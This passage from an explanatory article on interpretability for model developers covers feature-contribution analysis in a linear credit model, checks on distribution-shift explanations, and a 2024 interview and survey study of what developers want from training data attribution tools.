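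| | Income's contribution | Job history's contribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 10 points | 4 points | 14 points |
| After deletion, possibility 1 | 5 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| After deletion, possibility 2 | 9 points | 0 points | 9 points |

In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the subgroups' averages for that feature. The test customers are the same before and after, so the averages don't change. In possibility 1, the weight on income has fallen from 0.01 to 0.005, so the developer might check how the deleted records measured income. In possibility 2, the model has stopped using job history, so the developer should look at that feature.

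The comparison needs the same precautions as any other retraining experiment, and the developer should also use the same reference data for both models. Correlated features need extra care because retraining may shift weight from one to another with little effect on the model's predictions.

Explanations of distribution shift can be checked in a similar way. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tests whether performance recovers when the features with the highest scores return to their original distribution. It also proposes removing those features and retraining the model. If the shift then reduces performance less, the attribution has identified features that the model's performance depended on.

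### What developers can use

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they make possible, and should test those decisions. One of their examples is choosing training data with influence functions, for which they cite a robot-learning study that achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. But an explanation's usefulness also depends on whether it gives developers the kind of information they need.

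Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed six people who developed machine learning models and four who used them, in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. The developers saw the training data as the main way to improve a model and often blamed bad data for its errors, while the users had little interest in the data. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution, although a few developers used feature attribution to debug models or check their reasoning.

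The researchers then surveyed 31 people who had developed models. Each worked through two imaginary debugging tasks, one with a bird classifier and the other with a credit-scoring model, and chose what a debugging tool should show. They could see the effect of removing, relabelling or giving more weight to between one and ten training examples.

| Choice | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Giving examples more weight | 39% |
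| Removing examples | 38% |
| Relabelling examples | 23% |
| Viewing ten examples | 64% |
| Viewing one or two examples | 0% |

The differences between the three actions were not statistically significant, but the preference for ten examples was. Nobody chose to see the effect of removing a single example, which is what most research on data attribution tries to estimate. Participants said a group gave them a better overview of the error, though some wanted it small enough to inspect. Since ten was the maximum, the survey can't show whether they would have preferred larger groups. Readable patterns like Gopher's might meet these needs, but the survey did not test them.

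The participants' choice of action depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Those who suspected a lack of variety in the training data wanted to add examples, while others suspected wrong labels. A tool that shows only the effects of removal would help only some of them test their ideas. In the two-hospital example, the small hospital needs to know what adding patients would do, and the large one needs to know what correcting the labels would do. Removing patients would not show either effect.

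The evidence is limited because Nguyen and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts and tested them on a mock-up with an unfamiliar interface. They also recorded which information people preferred, not whether it helped them repair a model. One interviewee suggested combining training data attribution with feature attribution for debugging, and the researchers recommend studying this. They suggest that showing relevant training examples beside the feature scores could help developers notice when a similarity between training and test cases has led the model to a wrong prediction.
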